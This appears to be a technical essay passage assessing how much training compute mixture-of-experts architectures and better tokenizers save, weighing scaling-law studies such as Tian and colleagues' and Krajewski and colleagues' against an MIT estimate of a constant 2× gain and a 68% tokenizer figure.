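Li and colleagues trained much larger models, nearly 200 with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They compared MoE and dense models with the same total number of parameters because a deployed model has to hold all its experts in memory, including those a given token doesn't use. They tuned both designs before comparing them. Their preferred MoE began with a dense layer, used a shared expert for every token, and divided the rest of each layer's capacity among many small experts.

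At 2 billion parameters and about 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best MoE model scored 0.4857 bits per character and the dense model 0.4921. A dense model with 1.75 times as much compute scored 0.4808. Interpolating between the two dense results gives a compute gain of about 1.4× for MoE.

Li and colleagues included the higher-compute dense run as a rough allowance for running time, because MoE training usually uses hardware less efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues say the MoE models approach the performance of dense models trained with roughly twice the compute, which is accurate for the 2-billion-parameter models.

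The twofold figure isn't accurate for the larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the best MoE model used 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOP and beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute, scoring 0.4543 against 0.4594 (lower is better). After both were fine-tuned on example tasks, the MoE model also scored higher on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The compute gain is therefore more than 1.9×.

Extending the line through the two dense results gives about 2.4×. This estimate is rough because the dense run with less compute used only about 10 tokens per parameter, and a smaller dense model might have done better with the same compute. The dense run with more compute used the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so the lower bound of 1.9× is more reliable. These results are a poor basis for an upper limit of 2×.

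The finding that an activation rate of about 20% is best doesn't settle how large the gain could be. It held at both 2 and 7 billion parameters, but with total size and training compute fixed. Under those limits, a lower activation rate leaves fewer active parameters, so the model can be trained on more tokens. If the rate is too low, too few parameters process each token. A developer with spare memory could instead add experts and keep the number of active parameters the same, which would lower the activation rate without reducing the parameters used for each token.

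The gain also depends on the design of the experts. One of the 2-billion-parameter models had only eight large routed experts per layer and sent each token to one of them and to the shared expert. It scored 0.4907, barely better than the dense model, for a gain of about 1.1×. It also had a higher activation rate, about 27%, so the size of the experts may not explain the whole difference.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate ends in 2023, so they exclude newer ways of scaling MoE models. But three of their five sources are from 2024 or 2025, and at least two of those test newer designs. The gain available to developers in 2023 may therefore have been smaller than the best gains reported in these papers.

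The MoE models also needed more text. At 2 billion parameters, the best one trained on 299 billion tokens, 4.6 times as many as the dense model with equal compute. To remove the advantage of extra text, Li and colleagues trained MoE models on a smaller dataset, repeated several times. The 7-billion-parameter MoE models did slightly worse with repeated text but still beat the dense model at equal compute.

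### OLMoE and the comparison of ten architectures

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open mixture-of-experts language model. Gundlach and colleagues note that the paper reports larger gains than their other sources but does not include a controlled comparison at equal compute.

They have a good reason to give such a result less weight, but it is less clear why they should give it almost none when setting an upper bound. Leaving it out makes sense for a best guess. Their figure is supposed to be conservative, so that the true gain is unlikely to exceed it, and a larger estimate should therefore widen the range even if it is less certain.

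*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compares how ten architectures scale, including ordinary transformers, the Switch Transformer (an early MoE model) and designs that replace attention. It concludes that architecture matters for scaling and that the best design can change with model size. Gundlach and colleagues read it as showing, with noisy results, that MoE and dense models scale similarly.

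Similar scaling would mean that the gain from MoE stays roughly constant as compute grows, but that gain could be any size. This source is therefore relevant to whether one multiplier can describe MoE at every scale, but it offers little support for any particular multiplier. If the best architecture changes with size, a multiplier estimated from small models may not apply to larger ones.

### Earlier speedups

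Early estimates for MoE transformers were much higher than 2×. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) reports pretraining up to 7 times as fast as T5-Base and T5-Large, two of Google's dense language models, with the same computational resources. The speedup was 4× against T5-XXL, a much larger T5 model. Sanderson and colleagues take their 7× figure from this paper, but the MIT appendix doesn't cite that result.

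The advantage may shrink with scale, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers, because "up to 7×" is the best case and the comparison with T5-XXL involved a different MoE model.

A speedup over a particular dense model can also be larger than the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an MoE model with 1 billion active parameters reaches a certain loss after 100 billion tokens, and a dense model with 1 billion parameters needs 800 billion tokens to get there. The speedup is 8×. But at 800 tokens per parameter, a larger dense model trained on fewer tokens could reach the same loss with less compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is less than 8×.

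According to Chinchilla's loss formula, a dense model with 2.9 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 160 billion tokens. This would take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10²¹, so the gain would be 4.7×. The MoE model might also have a bad split between parameters and tokens, in which case the true gain would be higher. Readers can't tell from a published speedup which effect is larger unless the researchers tried several sizes of both designs.

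Clark and colleagues (2022) studied this more systematically in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. According to He, they found that adding experts improved language models without increasing the compute needed to run them, but that the efficiency gain levelled off beyond a certain model size. Krajewski and colleagues (2024) later attributed the plateau to the use of a fixed number of training tokens. When they adjusted the number of tokens to suit the compute budget, they found that MoE models were consistently more efficient than dense ones.

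So the early evidence that MoE helps less in large models came at least partly from training small and large models on the same number of tokens, which may be enough for a small model but far too few for a large one.

### Equal compute can hide a large difference in time

Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, compared PEER with their own design. MoRE uses less computation to choose among many experts by replacing the router's large weight matrix with two much thinner ones. They matched PEER and MoRE in total parameters and FLOP per token, and trained a standard MoE with similar FLOP per token but fewer total parameters. They trained each model on 1 billion tokens using four Nvidia B200 chips.

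| Design | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE, 256 experts | 24.26 | 20.4 minutes |
| MoRE, 1,792 experts | 24.13 | 25.8 minutes |
| PEER, about 150,000 experts | 24.17 | 390.1 minutes |

PEER, MoRE and the standard MoE use nearly the same number of FLOPs, but on the same chips PEER took 15 times as long as MoRE and 19 times as long as the standard MoE. A likely reason is that each token used 448 tiny PEER experts, whose weights the chip had to fetch from scattered places in memory. GPUs are much better at multiplying large blocks of numbers than at fetching many small ones.

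The exact ratio may change, because Wong and colleagues based their version of PEER on public code, and someone trying to promote PEER might have optimized it more. They wrote a routine that nearly doubled the speed of applying its experts, but a large gap remained.

Ordinary MoE models have a milder version of the same problem. When Riquelme and colleagues added experts to every second block of their smallest image model, training compute rose by 35% and training time by 144%. In one of their larger models, compute rose by 38% and time by 85%. Some of the extra time goes into moving data between the chips that hold different experts.

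This doesn't make the FLOP-based gain wrong, since Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain savings in FLOP. But developers pay for chips by the hour, so a design that halves the FLOP may not halve the bill.

### How well each paper fits

Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of 2× for a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 4.5 times the compute of Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter MoE runs, and 650 times the larger budget in He's paper. Some later scaling laws imply that the gain rises with compute, which would make 2× too low for Gundlach and colleagues' budget even if it is about right for the smaller runs.

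In the table below, the gains for He and for Li and colleagues are conversions from their published losses or perplexities.

| Paper | Comparison | Gain | Fitness for a language-model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riquelme and colleagues | Image classifiers, training compute at similar accuracy | 2.0–2.6× on the training task; about 1.0–1.5× on ImageNet after further training | Poor, because it doesn't test language |
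| He | Language models at equal compute, with experts in one block | 1.4–1.6× for standard MoE; 1.6–1.9× for PEER (on C4) | Good comparison, but very small runs |
| Li and colleagues | Language models with equal total parameters and compute | About 1.4× at 2 billion parameters; over 1.9× at 7 billion | Good, though the fixed total size may understate the gain |
| *OLMoE* | Language models, without a controlled equal-compute comparison | Larger than in the other cited papers, according to Gundlach and colleagues | Weak, but relevant to an upper bound |
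| Tay and colleagues | Ten architectures at different scales | No multiplier | Relevant only to whether the gain changes with scale |
| Fedus and Zoph | Pretraining speed against dense T5 models | Up to 7×; 4× against T5-XXL | Weak, because a speedup may differ from the compute gain |
| Clark and colleagues | MoE language models of different sizes, with fixed training tokens | A gain that levels off with size | Weak for large models, because of the fixed tokens |
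| Wong and colleagues | PEER, MoRE and standard MoE at similar FLOP per token | No dense baseline | Useful only for comparing compute with running time |

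## Does the mixture-of-experts gain grow with training compute?

The gain from mixture-of-experts (MoE) probably grows with training compute, but slowly. Two scaling studies compare MoE and dense models across many training budgets, and both find that the compute-equivalent gain rises by roughly 10% to 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. They disagree far more about the size of the gain. For sparse designs at 10²⁰ FLOP, one estimates about 5× and the other about 20×.

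### What three hundred models showed

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They measured the compute-equivalent gain of an MoE model over a dense one at equal loss, which they call "efficiency leverage". Their main comparisons cover budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and their tables list some runs of up to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

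They set the baseline more carefully than most studies do. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size for dense and MoE models separately, and found that MoE models train best with larger batches, because each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. They also fitted the best split between model size and training tokens for each design. By their fits, an MoE model at 10²² FLOP should train on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense one, so training both on the same amount of text can easily leave the MoE model undertrained.

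The experiments started from a model that sends each token to two of 64 experts and to one shared expert, and varied one feature at a time. To change the activation ratio, they kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total number from 2 to 256. Models with more total experts had a lower loss at every compute budget.

Tian and colleagues then varied granularity, which is how finely the experts are divided, measured as twice the width of the network divided by the width of one expert's hidden layer. Their models ranged from 64 large experts with two used per token to 512 small experts with 16 used per token, which kept the compute per token the same. As the experts got smaller, loss fell until granularity reached about 12, then rose. When they weakened the part of the training objective that spreads tokens evenly among experts, somewhat larger experts did best. Shared experts,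 dense early layers and the share of compute spent on attention all made less difference.

The gain over dense models grew with compute at every activation ratio tested. One plausible reason is that an expert in a very sparse model is trained on only a few percent of the text, which may be too little in a small run.

### Working out the gain

Tian and colleagues combined these results into one formula:

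gain = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²).

C is the MoE model's training compute and G is its granularity. Â is approximately the activation ratio plus 0.0163, a constant that makes the gain level off as experts are added. The fitted coefficients are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. Since Â is below 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain.

The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but we can infer that they are 10 for compute and 2 for granularity, because those bases reproduce both the predicted gain of just over 7× at 10²² FLOP and the best granularity of about 12.

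Take an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12. Â is then 0.0473, and the two granularity terms add up to −0.20. At 10²² FLOP, the other two terms give 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.44. The exponent is therefore −0.65, and 0.0473 to that power is 7.2. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the exponent is only −0.42 and the gain is 3.6×. The same calculation for two coarser designs gives:

| Design | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
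|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% active, granularity 12 | 3.6× | 5.1× | 7.2× |
| 3.1% active, granularity 2 | 2.6× | 3.7× | 5.3× |
| 25% active, granularity 2 | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.1× |

Using natural logarithms for granularity changes the gains very little. The first design would gain 3.4× at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 6.9× at 10²², and the last would gain 2.0× at 10²². But natural logarithms would put the best granularity at about 33, which doesn't match the experiments.

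So 2× is a reasonable figure for MoE models that use a quarter of their experts for each token, but much too low for sparser ones. The gain also grows faster in sparser models. Each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 26% when 3.1% of experts are active and by 11% when 25% are. Granularity doesn't affect the growth rate, because the formula has no term that combines it with compute.

The last column of the table is an extrapolation to about 33 times the largest compute budget in the main comparisons and 17 times the largest run in the paper's tables. Extrapolating down to the 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of the MIT ablations gives a gain of about 1.5× for the best of the three designs. If the gain depends on scale in this way, a constant 2× is too high for tiny models and too low for large ones.

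The formula may be inaccurate even within the tested range. Tian and colleagues varied the features separately and assumed that their effects were largely independent, so they may have missed interactions. They also modelled loss as a pure power law of compute, with no irreducible loss, but this simplification is unlikely to have produced the growth they found. If the true gain were constant, the MoE model would be closer than the dense model to the irreducible loss at any given budget. Its total loss would therefore fall more slowly in percentage terms, and fitting a pure power law would make the gain appear to shrink as compute increased.

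### A test at larger scale

To test the formula, Tian and colleagues trained two much larger models on the same 1 trillion tokens. The MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token, which it sent to 12 of 384 small experts and one shared expert. The dense model used all 6.1 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needed roughly 7.1 times as much compute. The two final losses were within 0.01 of each other.

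The MoE run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, roughly 17 times the largest budget in the main comparisons. The fitted formula gives a gain of 6× to 7× for this design at that budget. This is good evidence that the gain keeps growing beyond the fitted range, but it comes from only one pair of models.

Training both models on the same number of tokens probably made little difference here, though it can favor one design, as in the Switch Transformer speedups. Although the dense model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, far more than the usual 20, Chinchilla's loss formula implies that a dense model of the best size would have needed only about 6% less compute to reach the same loss. By Tian and colleagues' own fits, the dense model was trained on about three times its optimal number of tokens, and the MoE model on about four times its optimal number.

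The small gap in loss matters more. By Chinchilla's formula, a difference of 0.01 at this level corresponds to almost a fifth of the compute. The gain would be about 6× if the MoE model's loss were 0.01 higher than the dense model's and 8.5× if it were 0.01 lower. The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss. Its introduction reports that the MoE model did, but its detailed results describe that model as nearly matching the dense one.

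The MoE model averaged 45.5 on benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. The MoE model did better at reading comprehension and most of the coding tests, but much worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. A saving measured by loss therefore won't apply equally to every ability.

### Where the 20× comes from

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) give a much higher estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They conclude that an MoE model trained optimally with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the saving exceeds 40× beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. If the saving doubles between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, it grows by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, which is between the two growth rates from Tian and colleagues' formula.

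They ran over 100 experiments, mostly on MoE models whose expert layers held 64 times as many parameters as each token used. For both designs they fitted formulas like Chinchilla's, with an extra term for granularity in the MoE one:

- Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127
- MoE: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

In the MoE formula, N is the total number of parameters, excluding the vocabulary table. Loss falls faster with added training tokens for MoE models than for dense ones (an exponent of 0.147 against 0.127), which is why Krajewski and colleagues say that MoE models need longer training to become competitive but scale better after that.

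These formulas do imply a gain of about 20×. For 1.93 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute, Krajewski and colleagues recommend an MoE model with 1 billion active parameters, trained on 29 billion tokens, and predict a loss of 2.49. According to the dense formula, the dense model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 3.7 billion parameters and is trained on 160 billion tokens. Training it takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 19 times as much as the MoE model.

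The experiments were much smaller than that. The largest MoE model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which only about 86 million were active, and no run used more than 130 billion tokens, so no MoE run can have used more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even the figure for 10²⁰ FLOP is therefore an extrapolation, and the figure for 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolates five orders of magnitude further. The recommended model in the example above has more than ten times as many active parameters as any model in the experiments.

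The implied difference in loss is also surprisingly large. At the MoE model's budget of 1.93 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the dense formula predicts a loss of 2.90, which is 0.41 higher than the MoE model's. In He's equal-compute comparisons, at somewhat smaller budgets, the difference never exceeded 0.15, although those models had experts in only one block.

Tian and colleagues offer three explanations for the disagreement. They define granularity differently, so the same value means an expert half the size. They tuned the training settings for each budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Their basic design also activated one routed expert in 32 rather than one in 64. Putting Krajewski and colleagues' activation ratio and expert size into Tian and colleagues' formula gives about 5.5× at 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4.6× for the fine-grained design in the table above. So sparsity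 and expert size explain little of the difference between 5× and 20×. The training settings could explain more, especially if they suited the dense models badly.

I put much more weight on the lower estimate. It comes from larger runs with better-tuned baselines, and its formula roughly predicted the result of an even larger run.

### Sparsity at a fixed budget

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) also studied how sparse an MoE model should be. For each compute budget, they varied the total number of parameters and the share of inactive experts, then fitted a surface to the losses. When they let the total size grow freely, the sparser model always had the lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same compute could train them on more tokens.

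One reader of the paper's charts estimated a gain of about 3× when one expert in eight is active and 6× when one in 30 is. The main text reports losses, not compute multipliers, so these figures depend on how accurately the reader converted losses into multipliers. They are plausible but somewhat high. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives 2.1× to 2.6× for one in eight and 3.3× to 4.4× for one in 30, depending on granularity.

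Abnar and colleagues found no significant change in the slope of loss against sparsity as training compute grew. The same reduction in loss corresponds to a larger compute gain at larger scale, because a dense model improves more slowly there. Suppose sparsity always lowers the loss by 0.1, and the dense model's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.093, as in the MIT experiments. When the dense model's reducible loss is 1.0, lowering it by 0.1 is equivalent to training with 3.1 times as much compute. With about 11 times as much compute, the dense model's reducible loss is 0.8, and the same reduction is equivalent to a gain of 4.2×. The results are therefore compatible with a growing gain, though showing one would require quite precise measurements of the slopes.

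The gain may not keep growing if memory limits the total number of parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that, with the total fixed, the best sparsity falls as compute grows. (They write in their summary that it rises, but their explanation there, that too much sparsity hurts a model that is small for its budget, supports a fall.) A developer who adds compute but not memory should eventually activate a larger share of the parameters.

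They also found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss, though for most other kinds of task the loss predicted performance well at any sparsity. Ling-mini-beta, however, beat its dense counterpart on both reading-comprehension tests.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* and concluded that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow, from 43% for a model with 20 billion parameters to 20% for one with a trillion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that sparser is better, because they held the total size and the number of training tokens fixed. Activating more parameters then takes more compute, and their optimum is the share that gives the lowest loss regardless of compute. When they take compute into account, they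 recommend 5% to 9%. They don't compare their models with dense ones, so their results don't give a compute-equivalent gain.

### A theory with equal exponents

The mathematics of MoE models offers some support for a constant gain. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper bound on the error of an idealized MoE transformer. The bound has three parts:

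error ≲ N_act^(−2s/m) + N_act/n + R/n.

N_act is the number of active parameters, n is the number of training examples, s is the smoothness of the target function, and m is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from estimating its parameters with limited data. R is the penalty for routing, which increases with the number of active experts and with the logarithm of the ratio of total to active experts.

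Balancing the first two terms gives the same exponents as for a dense model if model size is measured in active parameters. Routing mainly changes the constants. If real models behaved like this, the gain would be the same multiplier at every scale.

But the bound covers the worst case. Two designs can have upper bounds with the same exponent even if one improves faster in practice. The theory also uses squared error on smooth functions instead of next-token loss on text, and it doesn't assume that experts specialize in useful ways. Zoubeirou a Mayaki describes it as a conservative baseline and expects specialization to bring larger gains. The theory shows that a constant gain is possible in principle, but the measurements are better evidence about language models.

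### Was 2× right for 2023?

Forethought objects to the MIT study's constant 2× because later work finds a larger gain that grows with compute. It cites the 7× from Tian and colleagues and the 20× from Krajewski and colleagues, and says it is uncertain which rate of growth is correct. The objection holds even without the 20×, because Tian and colleagues' formula gives 7.4× for the fine-grained design at the MIT study's 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

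Gundlach and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently found better ways to scale the number of experts. They accept that these improvements might depend on scale, but their study only covers innovations up to 2023.

This is a fair defense when it comes to small experts. Krajewski and colleagues published their work on granularity in February 2024, and they describe another 2024 paper, which split experts into smaller ones and added shared experts, as concurrent. The idea wasn't entirely new, since they cite a 2023 study that varied the size of the blocks in sparse layers. But they say the usual practice was to make each expert as large as the feed-forward block it replaced.

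High sparsity, however, was well established by 2023. The 2021 Switch Transformer sent each token to a single expert, and its best configuration had 64 experts, according to Krajewski and colleagues. The largest models in two 2022 papers, one of which introduced Google's GLaM, also had 64 experts. Using one or two of 64 experts gives an activation ratio of 1.6% or 3.1%, both lower than Ling-mini-beta's 3.4%.

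Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of around 3× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for such a model, with full-sized experts and one or two of 64 active. This figure is rough because full-sized experts have a granularity of about 0.5 on their scale, and the coarsest experts they tested had a granularity of 2. Krajewski and colleagues' formulas give about 12× for full-sized experts at the same budget, but they probably overstate the gain here too.

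The date limit explains most of the difference between 2× and 7×, because most of that difference comes from smaller experts. Even with the limit, the best guess for 2023 is about 3×, which is above the MIT study's upper bound.

The date limit is a weaker reason to keep the gain constant. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the growth rate depends on the activation ratio, not on the size of the experts. If that holds for full-sized experts, the gain from the sparse designs of 2021 and 2022 would already have grown by 26% to 30% with each tenfold increase in compute.

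The reply also doesn't apply to estimates that run past 2023. MIT FutureTech's summary of the research extends to 2025, with a budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and by then developers were using small experts. For this fine-grained design, the formula gives a gain of nearly 10× at that budget, although the budget is almost 700 times the largest in the main comparisons behind the formula.

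## What does the 68% tokenizer figure measure?

The 68% is the extra compute needed to train on German text with a tokenizer made for English. Gundlach and colleagues took it from *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* by Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), which doesn't compare old tokenizers with new ones. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how much compute better tokenizers have saved, and Gundlach and colleagues were right to leave it out of their main total. Later experiments suggest that the saving could be close to nothing or well above 1.68×, depending on which older tokenizer is the baseline.

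### Where the 68% comes from

Ali and colleagues built 24 tokenizers, half from English text and half from a mix of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The vocabularies had between 33,000 and 100,000 entries. Some tokenizers used byte-pair encoding (BPE), and others used Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. For each tokenizer, the team trained a language model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 52.6 billion tokens. Two more models used GPT-2's tokenizer, one for English and one for all five languages.

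The 68% comes from a calculation separate from these training runs. Ali and colleagues multiplied the compute a model uses per token by the average number of tokens per word. For German documents, a multilingual Unigram tokenizer with 50,000 entries required the least compute, at 2.91 billion FLOP per word. An English Unigram tokenizer with 100,000 entries required the most, at 4.88 billion, or 68% more.

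Nearly all of this gap comes from the language of the text. Both vocabularies have 50,000 entries, so each token takes the same amount of compute, but the English tokenizer needs 1.63 times as much compute as the multilingual one on German text because it splits German words into more pieces. On English documents, the English tokenizer needs about 6% less compute than the multilingual one.

The absolute compute figures look wrong. For the model dimensions that Ali and colleagues list, their formula gives about 24 billion FLOP per token. Every word takes at least one token, so the compute per word should be at least that high, but their figures are all below 5 billion. They may have used the dimensions of a smaller model, which would exaggerate the effect of a large vocabulary on compute. This problem doesn't affect the 1.63 figure, because the compute per token cancels out.

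A compute-equivalent gain also requires equal performance, which this calculation doesn't consider. It assumes that a developer has to process a fixed set of documents. Ali and colleagues apparently trained the models with English tokenizers only on English, so they couldn't have measured how well a model learns German when an English tokenizer splits the text into more tokens.

The same team built both tokenizers for the same study, and both use the same algorithm, so the comparison also isn't between an older and a newer method. The historical estimate by Ho and colleagues relies on English benchmarks, for which an English tokenizer is the right choice.

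The paper's closest thing to a historical comparison is its test of GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019. On English documents, this tokenizer takes 7% to 8% more compute per word than the new English tokenizers of about the same size. But the model that used it had the second-highest average accuracy of the 13 models on English tasks. All 13 trained on the same number of tokens, so they used nearly the same compute. Ali and colleagues trained each model only once, and the averages were within about two percentage points of each other, so the ranking could easily be noise. Still, the results show no sign of a large gain since 2019.

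### Fewer tokens, bigger vocabulary

A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens in a text but makes each token more expensive to process. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, approximate the training compute per character as

6 × (N + Vd) × f(V),

where N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, V is the number of vocabulary entries, d is the width of the network, and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. They fitted f(V) to tokenizers with 1,000 to about a million entries. For a network with 2.87 billion parameters outside the vocabulary and a width of 3,200, the formula gives these costs:

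| Vocabulary entries | Characters per token | Billion FLOP per character |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 32,000 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 64,000 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 128,000 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 256,000 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Increasing the vocabulary from 8,000 to 64,000 entries reduces the compute needed by about 16%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 entries, the compute needed varies by less than 3%, because the most useful words and word parts are already in the vocabulary and each further entry shortens the tokenized text only slightly. The vocabulary takes up a smaller share of the compute in a larger network, so the vocabulary size that minimizes compute is larger.

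The formula leaves out how easy the tokens are to predict and how much the model learns from them, so a tokenizer that produces shorter sequences can still result in a worse model. One reason is that the model does less computation on each sentence when there are fewer tokens. Another is that it sees too few examples of rare tokens to learn them well. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Schmidt and colleagues that trained 54 models with 18 tokenizer variants and found no tendency for shorter sequences to give better results.

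### Comparing models in bits per byte

Bits per byte puts models with different tokenizers on the same scale:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ ln 2 ÷ bytes per token.

Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from natural-log units (nats) to bits. Suppose model A has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. Its loss is then 3.0 ÷ 0.693 ÷ 4.0 = 1.08 bits per byte. Model B has a loss of 3.3 nats per token, but its tokens average 4.6 bytes, so its loss is only 1.03 bits per byte. Model B predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

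Schaeffer and Koyejo object that bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenizers. They calculated that, on English web text, an untrained model that gives every token the same probability needs 3.24 bits per byte with a BPE vocabulary of about 24,000 entries and 3.93 with one of about a million. The tokenizer affects the score before any training because its vocabulary already reflects which strings are common in English. This is a good reason not to credit the network with the whole difference in a score. But a compute saving is a property of the tokenizer and the network together, so it should include what the tokenizer contributes.

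Their other objection matters more for measuring abilities than for measuring prediction. They compared models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores was close to zero for grammar and only −0.30 for school mathematics. A strong negative correlation would have meant that models that predict better also tend to score better. Noise is part of the reason, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. Even so, a saving measured in bits per byte may not carry over to a particular task.

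### From words to subwords

Early language models usually read text as whole words or as single characters. A whole-word vocabulary always leaves some words out, and the model has to treat those as unknown. Characters can spell anything, but they make sequences several times longer. Subword tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones into parts. One of the first was WordPiece, from a 2012 paper on Japanese and Korean voice search. Sennrich and colleagues adapted BPE, a compression algorithm from 1994, for machine translation in the mid-2010s, and Unigram followed in 2018. GPT-2's version of BPE starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any string.

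Since then, most of the visible change in tokenizers has been in vocabulary size. GPT-2's vocabulary had about 50,000 entries, Llama 2's had 32,000, Llama 3's has 128,000 and Gemma 3's has 262,000.

To compare tokenizers fairly across periods, researchers would train the same architecture on the same English text with a tokenizer from each period. They would give each tokenizer the same compute and its own best model size, then compare the results in bits per byte and on benchmarks. Word-level models would need a way to spell out unknown words, because otherwise they would not have to predict the hardest ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't provide this comparison. Their LSTM, which represents the technology of 2012, uses GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019, so its results already include any gain from switching to subwords.

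### What equal-compute tests show

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, come closest to such a comparison. They trained 320 models with five ways of splitting English text into tokens, using up to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, and looked for the best model size at each budget. Two of the tokenizers are versions of Llama 3's BPE tokenizer with most of the vocabulary disabled ("masked"), which makes the tokens shorter. SuperBPE allows tokens to cross word boundaries, so a common phrase can be a single token. These are the best results, in bits per byte:

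| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 1.0519 | 0.9027 |
| BPE, 90% masked | 3.71 | 0.9554 | 0.8466 |
| BPE, 75% masked | 4.16 | 0.9502 | 0.8469 |
| BPE, full vocabulary | 4.57 | 0.9461 | 0.8479 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.9532 | 0.8582 |

Interpolating between budgets converts these scores into compute savings. To match a BPE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, a character model needs about 6.2 times as much compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the ratio is 8.4. Both ratios are too high because the character models spent extra compute on a vocabulary of 148,000 symbols, far more than English needs. Without that extra compute, the ratio would be roughly 4 to 5 at either budget. So switching from characters to subwords probably cut the compute needed by a factor much larger than 1.68.

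The gain since GPT-2 looks much smaller. GPT-2's tokenizer averaged about 4.2 bytes per token on the text Kaplan and colleagues used, close to the figure for the 75% masked version here. Switching from that version to the full vocabulary saves about 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and nothing at 10²¹. At the largest budget, the masked versions are slightly ahead, but the differences are too small to mean much by themselves.

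Limisiewicz and colleagues put more weight on their fitted curves, in which the best number of bytes per token falls slowly as compute grows. They suspect that shorter tokens help because they give the model more computation for each piece of text. They used one learning rate throughout, so some of the differences could come from tuning.

Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models need larger vocabularies. They predict a best size of about 60,000 entries for a model with 7 billion parameters and over 200,000 for one with 70 billion, so they consider the 32,000 entries of Llama 2 70B far too few. This seems to contradict the result from Limisiewicz and colleagues, but the two studies varied different things. Tao and colleagues changed the size of the vocabulary, which takes up a larger share of the compute in a small model than in a large one, while Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the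 length of the tokens and kept the compute used by the vocabulary nearly constant.

The direct tests of the vocabulary predictions are weak. When trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with a vocabulary of 35,000 entries averaged 48.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for a model with 32,000 entries. With 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and a relatively long training run, a model with 43,000 entries scored 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for one with 32,000. Tao and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and even the largest improvement they highlight, from 29.1% to 32.0% on a set of science questions, is only about one and a half times its standard error.

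Their loss measure is also open to question. It subtracts the loss of a simple model that uses only how common each token is. Tao and colleagues defend it by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this correlation arises almost entirely because larger models do better on both measures. Once they removed the effect of model size, it fell to 0.057. On the same runs, bits per character was always best with the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000 entries, while the other measure was best with between 10,000 and 48,000.

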